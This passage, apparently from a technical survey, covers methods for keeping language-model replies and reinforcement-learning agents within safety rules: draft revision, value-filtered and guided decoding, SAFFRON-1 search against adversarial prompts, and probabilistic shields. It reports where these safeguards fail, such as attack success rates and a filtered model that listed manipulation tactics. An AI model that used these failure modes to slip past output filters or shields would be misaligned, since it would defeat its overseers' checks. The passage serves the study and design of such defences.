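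These figures include first drafts that already passed, so a model could score well by writing good drafts rather than by revising well. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases when revising its own drafts. With those same drafts, Gemma 2 9B succeeded in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

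The failures often came from changing the draft by the wrong amount. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of words to add or remove in the checker's instructions to a model. When the instruction was anywhere from removing ten words to adding twenty, the typical revision by Qwen3 30B-A3B left the word count unchanged. The larger Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to cut, but added too few when asked to expand.

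Most failed runs also repeated an earlier draft exactly (79% to 90%, depending on the kind of constraint). Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how far the draft still was from the target.

The model may repeat itself because it copies from the earlier drafts in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the exact-length task by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback once a run had started to repeat, leaving only the current draft and its list of violations. The chance that the next revision broke out of the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%, so most of these runs still failed. It is therefore reasonable to stop the loop when a draft repeats and hand the message to a stronger model or a member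 of staff.

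## Steering text while it is being written

Selection and revision act only on a complete draft, after the assistant has already written the sister's address. Software can also intervene at each token, before the address appears.

Intervening early can make rare compliant replies much easier to reach. If a compliant reply depends on ten choices, and the generator gets each one right half the time, only one draft in 1,024 complies. Best-of-N would then need about a thousand drafts. With a recogniser that could identify the right choice at each step, the generator would need about two candidates per step, or 20 in total. This may be why Ji and colleagues' InferenceGuard, which steers the reply during writing, left far fewer violations than choosing among 200 finished drafts.

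### Predicting how a fragment will end

A classifier trained on finished replies can mistake a half-written refusal for a violation if the refusal begins by restating a harmful request. It will also probably pass the fragment "The delivery address is", whether the reply goes on to disclose the address ("14 Mill Lane") or withhold it ("something only your sister can ask us for").

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The model wrote that it didn't endorse illegal activities but could "certainly provide some". At that point the reply could still turn out safe or unsafe. One continuation gave advice that a judge labelled unsafe, and another offered tips on appraising and collecting jewellery.

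Steering instead relies on a forecast, the value function. If $r(x,y)$ is 1 when the finished reply $y$ complies and 0 when it doesn't, the value of the first $t$ tokens is

$$V(x,y_{1:t})=P_\pi\big(r(x,y)=1\mid x,y_{1:t}\big)$$

The subscript $\pi$ means the generator writes the rest of the reply unaided. The same fragment therefore has a higher value with a generator that usually goes on to refuse, and a developer who changes the generator must re-estimate the values. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible token, weighted by the generator's probabilities for those tokens.

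Nobody has to label fragments to train a value function. The procedure uses an ordinary judge of finished texts:

1. The generator writes several complete replies to each of many prompts.
2. The judge labels each finished reply as compliant or not.
3. Every fragment of a reply receives the label of the whole reply.
4. A small network learns to predict the label from the fragment.

If 70% of the replies that begin with a certain fragment end up complying, 70% of that fragment's labels are positive, and the best prediction is 0.7.

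Einbinder and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and 16 or 24 replies per prompt, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the judge, and its judgements matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples. The network reads the generator's internal state after each token, so it can use information the generator has already computed.

Forecasts made in the first quarter of a reply scored compliant replies higher than violations in about 95% of pairs, and forecasts from later quarters were hardly better. This suggests that the prompt and the opening words of a reply usually determine whether it complies. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first-quarter forecasts flagged between 53% and 78% of violations, depending on the dataset. However, the predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. One likely cause is that training gave extra weight to violations because they were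 rare.

### From a forecast to a choice of token

The oldest of the main steering rules follows from Bayes' theorem. The aim is to sample the next token as the generator would if its finished reply were certain to comply:

$$P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},r=1)=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,V(x,y_{1:t})}{V(x,y_{<t})}$$

To steer text while it is being written, the software multiplies each possible next token's probability by an estimate of how likely the finished text is to have a desired property if that token is chosen. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, gets this estimate from a classifier trained to predict whether the finished text will have the property.

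If the values are exact, the denominator at each step cancels the value from the step before. Multiplying all the token probabilities then gives $\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)/V(x)$ for the whole reply, where $V(x)$ is the value before the first token. This is the generator's distribution restricted to compliant replies. Rejection sampling with an oracle recogniser would produce the same distribution, but it would have to discard every failed draft.

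Bayes' rule has no setting for the strength of the steering. The *exponential tilt* adds one by choosing a new distribution $q$ that balances a high expected value against divergence from the generator:

$$\max_q\;\sum_{y_t}q(y_t)\,V(y_t)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{y_t}q(y_t)\log\frac{q(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

Here $V(y_t)$ is short for the value after adding the token $y_t$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(y_t)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

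$$V(y_t)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{q(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}+1\right)-\mu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q(y_t)\propto\pi(y_t)\,e^{\lambda V(y_t)}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the probabilities don't change, and a larger $\lambda$ moves more probability to tokens with high values. The same formula could apply to complete replies, with $r$ in place of $V$, but rescaling would then require summing over every possible reply.

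ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, adds the value to a token's probability instead of multiplying the two. Einbinder and colleagues' version takes the $K$ most likely tokens, scores each as $\pi(y_t)+w\,V(y_t)$ and always picks the one with the highest score. An improbable token can therefore be chosen because its value is high. With $w=1$, a token with probability 0.01 and value 0.95 beats one with probability 0.5 and value 0.4. Considering only the $K$ most likely tokens limits this problem.

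Einbinder and colleagues' own method, *value-filtered decoding*, uses a hard threshold $c$. It seeks the distribution closest to the generator's that never picks a token with a value below $c$. Let $Z_c$ be the total probability of the tokens that pass, and let $\pi_c$ be the generator's distribution over those tokens, divided by $Z_c$ so that it sums to 1. For any permitted $q$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_c)+\log\frac{1}{Z_c}$$

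The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the other reaches its minimum of zero when $q=\pi_c$. The best choice is therefore to drop the tokens below the threshold and rescale the rest. When a norm only bans certain strings, such as the names of forbidden tools, software can mask their tokens without estimating any values.

The table applies these rules to the next word after "The delivery address is". Each word counts as one token, and the probabilities and values are invented. The word "on" could lead to either "on her order confirmation" or the name of a street.

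| Next token | Generator | Value | Bayes | Tilt, $\lambda=2$ | Tilt, $\lambda=10$ | Filter, $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 45% | 0.05 | 4.6% | 14.0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| "on" | 30% | 0.80 | 48.7% | 41.7% | 25.9% | 54.5% |
| "something" | 15% | 0.90 | 27.4% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| "private" | 10% | 0.95 | 19.3% | 18.8% | 38.8% | 18.2% |
| Expected value after this token | 0.49 | | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

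The tokens that pass the filter have a total probability of 0.55, so the probability of "on" rises from 0.30 to $0.30/0.55\approx0.545$. Under the tilt with $\lambda=2$, "14" has a weight of $0.45\,e^{0.1}\approx0.50$ and "on" has $0.30\,e^{1.6}\approx1.49$. The four weights sum to 3.56, so the probability of "14" falls from 0.45 to 0.14.

A stronger tilt almost eliminates "14", but it also reorders the acceptable words. With $\lambda=10$, "private" goes from the least likely word to the most likely, although its value is only slightly higher than that of "something". The filter keeps the acceptable words in their original proportions and changes nothing if every candidate passes. ARGS picks "on" when $w=1$ and "private" when $w=2$.

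### What an exact filter would guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with the true value function never lowers the probability of a compliant reply. Their proof works backwards from the last token, showing that dropping the tokens with the lowest values cannot reduce the average value at any step.

A complete reply has a value of 0 if it violates the rule and 1 if it complies, so a filter with any positive threshold $c$ blocks the token that would complete a violation. The filter also can't run out of allowed tokens partway through a reply. The value of a fragment is the average over its possible next tokens, so if it is at least $c$, at least one of those tokens must also have a value of at least $c$. The exact filter therefore fails only on prompts where no opening token reaches the threshold, and it eliminates violations on all others.

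A threshold close to zero would suffice for this, but the software would then step in only when a violation was almost certain, and might have to force an unnatural ending onto a sentence. A higher threshold changes the reply's course earlier, at the price of also interfering with replies that would have turned out well. If $p$ is the probability that the generator complies with no help, the probability of interfering with a compliant reply satisfies

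$$P(\text{some }V_t<c\mid\text{compliant})\le\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Big|\,\text{compliant}\right]$$

With $p=0.95$ for every prompt and $c=0.2$, the bound is $0.25\times0.0526$, or about 1.3%. It applies to the whole reply, regardless of its length.

The proof compares how likely the text so far is among the generator's violations and among its compliant replies:

$$S_t=\frac{P(y_{1:t}\mid x,r=0)}{P(y_{1:t}\mid x,r=1)}=\frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

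This ratio starts at 1. In a compliant reply it may rise or fall with each token, but its expected next value always equals its current one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$. For the value to fall to 0.2 when $p=0.95$, the ratio must reach $4\times19=76$, which has a probability of at most $1/76$, or about 1.3%, in a compliant reply.

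When $p$ varies between prompts, the expectation in the bound simplifies to the overall odds of a violation, however unevenly the violations are spread. The phone company's assistant breaks the norm in 20% of replies, so a threshold of 0.2 would disturb at most 6% of its good replies. At the same threshold, the bound is 25% for a generator that complies half the time. It exceeds 100% for one that complies 10% of the time, so it is uninformative there.

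### What changes when the value is an estimate

Both guarantees require exact values. A trained network only approximates them, so the filter can block a good token or pass a bad one, and violations can increase. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the models were asked about manipulating people. The unsteered model responded with a warning, and the filtered model listed tactics.

Calibration can restore the limit on needless interventions. The operator collects compliant replies from the unsteered generator, records the lowest estimated value in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of these lowest values fall below it. With 860 compliant replies and $\alpha=0.05$, the operator picks the highest threshold that leaves no more than 42 of them below it. The probability of disturbing a new compliant reply is then at most 5%, if the new replies come from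 the same kind of prompts as the calibration set.

Calibration guarantees a limit on the disturbance to good replies, even with a poor estimator, but it does not limit violations. A poor estimator gives many good replies low values, which forces the threshold down and lets more violations through.

Errors in the estimates also affect the rules differently. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value, an exponential tilt can misplace at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability at each step. For errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 10% when $\lambda=2$ and 46% when $\lambda=10$. The filter changes only if an error moves a token's estimate across the threshold. In the delivery example, no value lies within 0.1 of the threshold of 0.2, so errors of this size would not affect the filter. If many values were close to the threshold, the filter could be more sensitive to errors than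 the tilt.

### What the trained filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on prompts from three safety datasets, with generators from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. At each step the software draws one token and keeps it if it passes. If it fails, the software draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. The table shows the results for two of the datasets as $\alpha$ increases.

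| $\alpha$ | HH-RLHF: violations | HH-RLHF: replies unchanged | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: tokens per second | BeaverTails: violations | BeaverTails: replies unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16% | 100% | | | 14% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 17.0% | 83% | 50.0% | 69 | 13.5% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 64% | 47.5% | 65 | 14.5% | 69% |
| 0.45 | 6.5% | 44% | 45.0% | 62 | 10.0% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 4.0% | 31% | 43.0% | 57 | 7.5% | 31% |
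| 0.85 | 4.0% | 13% | 42.0% | 45 | 5.0% | 15% |

The filter had no measurable effect on violations at $\alpha=0.05$, given standard errors of about two percentage points. The theoretical bound implies that an exact value function with a threshold of 0.2 would have disturbed fewer than 5% of the good HH-RLHF replies and stopped nearly all the violations.

The filter did, however, intervene in most of the violations. It changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF replies at this setting. Calibration allows it to change at most 5% of the compliant replies, which accounts for about four of those 17 percentage points. The other 13 or so must be violations, which make up 16% of the generator's replies. Those replies still ended badly, plausibly because a low threshold accepts any token slightly better than the one it rejects, and the reply continues in the same direction.

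Larger reductions required changing many more replies. At $\alpha=0.45$, violations fell by 59% on HH-RLHF and 29% on BeaverTails, but fewer than half of the replies were unchanged. An exact filter could bring violations close to zero, so these percentages also roughly estimate the share of the gap closed.

Helpfulness fell by eight points between the lowest and highest settings. This fall is hard to interpret because the judge was told to count a reply as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the request was unethical, and as unhelpful if it refused. Part of the fall is therefore the intended result of stopping violations.

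Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with ARGS and two methods based on the exponential tilt, all using the same value estimates. The filter's replies stayed closest in meaning to the unsteered ones, while the other methods changed every reply. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. When the unsteered reply was a violation, the filter did about as well as the others. Its advantage came from replies that were already good, which the other methods sometimes made worse.

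The researchers also tested the methods with random noise added to the value estimates. The filter was safer than one of the tilting methods in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the tilt was set to $\lambda=0.2$, which can favour one token over another by a factor of at most 1.22 per step. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's share of harmless replies fell from 93.5% to 87.5% at the highest noise level, while the tilt's stayed at 79.5%. So the filter was safer at these settings, but the experiment doesn't show that noise harms it less than the tilt.

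The judge that labelled the training replies also graded the results, so the grades don't reveal any violations that it misses.

### Searching several continuations at once

A filter cannot go back and change a token it has already accepted. *Beam search* works on several fragments at once. It extends each with several candidate tokens, scores all the results and keeps the best few. *Tree search* also explores how a candidate might continue before deciding whether to keep it.

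Beam search and tree search work well on reasoning problems, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that both were worse than best-of-N at preventing harmful replies to adversarial prompts. Llama 3 8B generated the text, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored it. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations (90 TFLOP) of computation, about 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, about 70% against beam search and about 80% against tree search.

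The main reason is the number of calls to the scoring model. Keeping eight fragments and trying four next tokens for each requires 32 scores per token, or 1,024 for a 32-token reply, compared with eight for best-of-8. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of candidates per fragment from two to four, beam search's attack success rate fell from 0.781 to 0.562, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. For tree search, looking two steps ahead lowered the rate only from 0.906 to 0.875. These tests used a tenth of the prompt set, and the two tree-search rates match 29 and 28 successes out of 32, so the difference may be a single prompt.

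The scorer may be another cause. Llama Guard classifies replies and doesn't predict how a fragment will end, so a search guided by its scores could keep fragments that only look harmless so far. Qiu and colleagues did not test a value function trained on outcomes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Their solution is to score every possible next token in one call. An ordinary scoring model $R$ reads a fragment $s$ with a candidate token $a$ attached and returns one number. Their *multifurcation reward model* $M$ reads only $s$ and returns a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary, trained so that

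$$M(s)_a\approx R(sa)$$

This resembles a network that returns the Q-values of all actions in a state, rather than one that evaluates each resulting state separately. With eight fragments, the search now needs eight calls per token, regardless of how many candidates it considers.

Training on the whole list would take a lot of computation, because the original classifier would have to score every possible continuation of every fragment. Qiu and colleagues train only on the token that actually came next in a collection of existing texts, which gives about four million scored examples. Most of the model's predictions came within one point of the classifier's scores, on a scale from −10 to 10.

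The method excludes tokens that never appear in the training texts, because their scores are arbitrary and a search for high scores might well select them. It also limits the search to tokens to which the generator assigns a reasonably high probability. When several fragments share an opening, it stores the computation for that opening and reuses it.

The table gives the attack success rates when every defence used the same amount of computation.

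| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 reduced successful attacks by 73% on the first set and 54% on the second, compared with 57% and 35% for best-of-N. It needed about 60 TFLOP to lower the attack success rate to 0.4, while best-of-N needed about 190. More search lowered the rate further, but slowly. On HEx-PHI, the rate was 82.7% when the search considered one fragment at a time, 55.8% with eight and 33.6% with 64.

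These results cover replies of at most 32 tokens, so a violation could still have appeared later. Qiu and colleagues gave examples to illustrate the quality of the replies but did not measure helpfulness on ordinary requests. In one example, the model describes itself as "a professional ethics enthusiast", and in another as a human rights advocate. Such phrases may indicate that the search favours text the classifier rates well over text a support assistant would plausibly write.

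The one-call model also works only with generators that divide text into tokens the same way it does, so a company that switches to a different family of models may have to train a new one-call model.

### Using other language models as the guide

A second language model can replace the value function. In DExperts, a method from 2021, an *expert* model trained on desirable text and an *anti-expert* trained on undesirable text each compute a number for every token. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, explain that a token gains probability if the expert finds it likely and the anti-expert doesn't. The software adds $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$ to the generator's own numbers, where $z^+$ comes from the expert and $z^-$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the steering. After the softmax, this multiplies each token's probability by

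$$\left(\frac{p^+(y_t)}{p^-(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and rescales. The ratio is closely related to value. If the expert imitated exactly the generator's compliant replies and the anti-expert exactly its violations, the ratio would be the factor by which each token changes the odds of compliance. In practice the two models learn from other texts, so the ratio also reflects differences in style and subject.

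Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, re-ran three early methods, DExperts, GeDi (2021) and PPLM (2020), on the HarmBench safety benchmark with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator. GeDi uses a language model that can imitate either desirable or undesirable text, and compares each token's probability in the two cases. PPLM adjusts the generator's internal state at every step to raise a classifier's score.

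| Method | Attack success | Refusals | Relative reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.0% | 27.5% | |
| PPLM | 48.5% | 47.0% | 28% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 37.0% | 70.5% | 45% |
| GeDi | 32.0% | 56.0% | 52% |
| DExperts | 29.0% | 66.5% | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 18.5% | 75.5% | 72% |

The safety instruction tells the model to be harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. It worked better than PPLM and came within eight points of DExperts, without using a second model. A company considering guided decoding should therefore compare it with a well-written prompt before committing to the extra computation.

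Chen and colleagues were comparing the older methods with their own, so they had less reason to find the best settings for the older ones. Their method trains a separate module that reads the generator's internal state and inserts a few extra vectors for the generator to attend to, updated every five tokens. It made generation 52% to 65% slower. The comparison did not include FUDGE, ARGS or value-filtered decoding, and the results for the older methods don't show how often the generator refused harmless requests under those methods.

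A guide can also make generation faster. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small model with stronger safety training to write the drafts, so the small model guides the large one as well as speeding it up.

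They first tried a fixed blend of the two models' probabilities. Giving the small model enough weight to improve safety severely damaged performance on school mathematics, because the small model was much less capable. The weight therefore has to depend on the request. Their method treats a low acceptance rate for drafted tokens, measured over short blocks of text, as a sign of danger. Both models tend to answer harmless requests, so their choices often match. The match rate falls on adversarial requests because the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies.

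When the match rate is high, the software mostly chooses from tokens that both models rank highly, and relies on the large model when that model's top choices are missing from the set. When the rate drops, it also allows tokens that only the small model ranks highly, which makes a refusal possible even if the large model would almost never have started one. Wang and colleagues report that this made the large model safer, kept it helpful on harmless requests and sped up generation.

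No classifier judges the text here, so the method depends on disagreement between the two models being a reliable sign of a violation. The models might also disagree because a harmless question is too hard for the small one, which would in effect be a false rejection. If both models would give the brother his sister's address, their choices match and the software does not intervene.

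## Shields that block actions in reinforcement learning

Guided decoding depends on an estimate of how a half-written reply will end. A shield similarly forecasts where an agent's actions will lead, but it usually calculates this from a model of the environment instead of learning it from labelled examples. If that model is right, the forecast is exact, and researchers can prove what the shield guarantees.

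*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes the classical shield, which allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding every bad state afterwards. In a partly random environment, this can rule out almost every action, because most carry some tiny risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the rule to allow actions whose risk is low enough.

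### From a model to a list of allowed actions

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) builds a shield from a specification and a model of the environment. The model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It needs to include only the features that matter for safety. For a delivery robot that must not fall down a staircase, the model might include the robot's position but not the address on its parcel.

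The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which expresses rules about sequences of events by adding operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot's rule could be "always stay off the stairs". A rule can also depend on the past, as in "keep the gate shut until the alarm is off". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules with a small automaton that records which relevant events have happened so far. The paper uses only safety formulas, which are rules whose every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" does not qualify, because at any point the robot might still deliver it.

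A program called a model checker then calculates the risk of each action $a$ in each state $s$:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from the next state $s'$. The formula therefore gives the risk of an action if the agent behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold.

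Suppose the robot has three ways past the staircase and the threshold is 0.05.

| Action | What can happen | Risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way round | The robot can't fall | 0 | Yes |
| Pass along the top step | It falls 2% of the time | 0.02 | Yes |
| Cut across a wet floor | It slides half the time to a spot where even the safest next move ends in a fall 60% of the time | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | No |

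If no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky ones, so the agent can still take a larger risk than the threshold permits. The model checker runs once, before training. It has to list every state of the model, which limits the tool to small environments.

Jansen and colleagues' relative shield blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest risk available. This fails when a risk-free action exists, because any positive risk is greater than every multiple of zero. The robot could never use the top step, however lenient the setting. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found this in their tests in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, where the relative shield blocked as much as the classical one.

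### Blocking before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that can restrict itself to such a list. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's chosen action if it is too risky. This works with any algorithm, but someone has to decide on the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed safe action (such as braking), the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

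Replacing actions complicates learning. Suppose the robot tries to cut across the wet floor, the shield sends it the long way round, and it arrives safely. If the learning algorithm attributes this success to crossing the wet floor, the robot learns to prefer crossing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the agent's value estimates on the action actually carried out.

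Post-shields usually intervene only when the next action would be unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can make an agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region. For example, a robot might approach the stairs, get turned back and approach them again. A second policy, called a *recovery policy*, can learn to take over earlier, when the agent is likely to enter an unsafe state. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recovery policy is especially useful when the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best policy.

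### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in an extension of MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava. On these tiles it had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents without a shield and with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and averaged five runs of each.

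With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agents also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but they kept falling in throughout training, so a penalty for each fall was not enough to stop the violations.

In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The shield's threshold was zero, and the model checker treated the adversary as always making the worst possible move for the agent. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal without getting caught, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary effectively and their rewards stayed low.

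The shield helped with this task because the agents did not have to learn by trial and error how to escape. But it had a large information advantage that few real environments offer. The software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model was correct by construction.

### How small risks add up

The robot's shield allows a 2% risk of falling each time the robot passes the stairs. If the robot does this 50 times, the probability of at least one fall is

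$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

No single action's risk exceeds the threshold of 0.05. But each risk calculation assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, and the shield doesn't enforce this.

Heck and colleagues instead set a limit $\nu$ on the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state. One of their shields keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has taken beyond the minimum. For an agent that doesn't randomise, it allows the next action as long as

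$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\big[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big]\le \nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ by this path. If the robot's limit is 0.05, its first pass along the top step uses 0.02 and its second uses $0.98\times0.02=0.0196$. A third would bring the total to 0.0588, so the shield sends the robot the long way round.

The total is accurate here because the robot either falls or continues along a single path. When chance can lead to several places, the total covers only the path the agent took. Heck and colleagues use an environment with five states to prove that this is a basic limitation.

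The example works like a lift that takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the limit on the probability of falling is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one floor falls half the time, which is within the limit, but a robot that takes it on both floors always falls. When the robot reaches the lower floor, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the upper one. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it permits the robot that always falls. If it blocks either, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit. So for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield of this kind can make every agent safe without interfering with any safe agent. The classical shield can do this when the limit is zero.

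Heck and colleagues' practical solution keeps the safety guarantee but blocks some actions unnecessarily. They start with the classical shield and go through a log of choices that an agent tried to make. They add permission for a choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still stays within the limit. In the lift example, the shield allows whichever shortcut appears first in the log and blocks the other. The shield can also learn during use by adding permissions between episodes, but adding them during an episode would break the guarantee.

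The table shows results for agents that learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, in brackets, the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The per-step shield allows an action if its risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest risk available.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Per-step | Learned during use | Built from a log |
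|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (about 100%) | 16.0% (54%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (about 100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) | 10.0% (20%) |

On these tasks, the per-step shield blocked either almost nothing or every action that carried a risk. The new shields stayed within the limit and gave the agents more freedom than the classical shield. They don't always allow more actions than the classical shield, though. When a drone chose its actions at random under a 20% limit, the shield that learned during use allowed 72% of them, the same as the classical shield. The per-step shield allowed 84% and kept the risk at 5.2%.

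The shield that learned during use checked 700 to 1,800 actions per second, while the classical one checked 2,200 to 2,900. In most cases, a shield built from a log nearly reached its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the lift problem by making the agent commit in advance. Their shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, which it must divide among the possible next states before each action. In the lift, a robot with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to either floor and 0 to the other, because the average is 0.5, but it can't assign 1 to both. The shield therefore lets either safe robot carry out its plan, while still ruling out the robot that would take both shortcuts. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also makes a remaining safety budget part of the agent's state. It hides the values of past observations from the agent,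 which might otherwise cherry-pick the favourable ones.

### When the model is uncertain

All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. If the robot's chance of falling from the top step is 2% in the model but actually 4%, two passes carry a 7.8% risk of a fall, and a shield that allows both lets the risk exceed the 5% limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate an interval for each probability. All the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and the shield assumes the worst values within them. For example, if the robot passes the stairs ten times without falling, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% interval for that one probability extends to 31%. After 100 safe passes, it extends only to 3.6%. A robust shield with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore block the top step at first and allow it later.

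The researchers prove that their shield is *sound*, which means that every policy it allows keeps the probability of a violation within the limit in all models that fit the intervals. Under some technical conditions, it is also *minimally restrictive*, which means that for every policy that is safe in all of those models, the shield allows one that earns at least as much reward, up to a small error. Even a minimally restrictive shield blocks many actions that are in fact safe when there are few samples, because the intervals are then wide.

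They compared this with shields that used single estimates, on two versions of each of three tasks. With small and moderate samples, the single-estimate shields often broke the safety limit while earning high rewards. The interval shields stayed within the limit but earned less until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. They measured safety on only 15 episodes per evaluation, so the proof is stronger evidence of the interval shields' safety than the experiment is.

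Their method needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent trains. They assume only that the designer knows which states can follow each action. A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, which prevents the agent from collecting more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore make the agent take a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield would allow it, so the shield doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

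In one environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe. A shield given the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the learned shield reduced it to 4.0%. However, the average reward was only 8.3 with the learned shield, compared with 19.9 with the other, because the learned shield's uncertainty made it more conservative than necessary.

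The result also depended on how far ahead the learned shield looked. Increasing the lookahead from six steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

Caution can also make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the learned shield had a threshold of 5%, but the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Most of the time, no action met the threshold, so the shield fell back on the actions that seemed least risky. These tended to be on routes the agent had already explored, because unexplored routes had wide intervals. The shield therefore kept the agent away from unexplored routes even if they were safer.

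### Checking Pac-Man's moves against a system of norms

Temporal logic suits rules such as "stay off the stairs", but legal and moral norms also have definitions, exceptions and conflicts. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a *normative supervisor*, which checks an agent's actions using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tested it on the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man collects pellets in a maze while ghosts hunt it. A special pellet temporarily lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for extra points.

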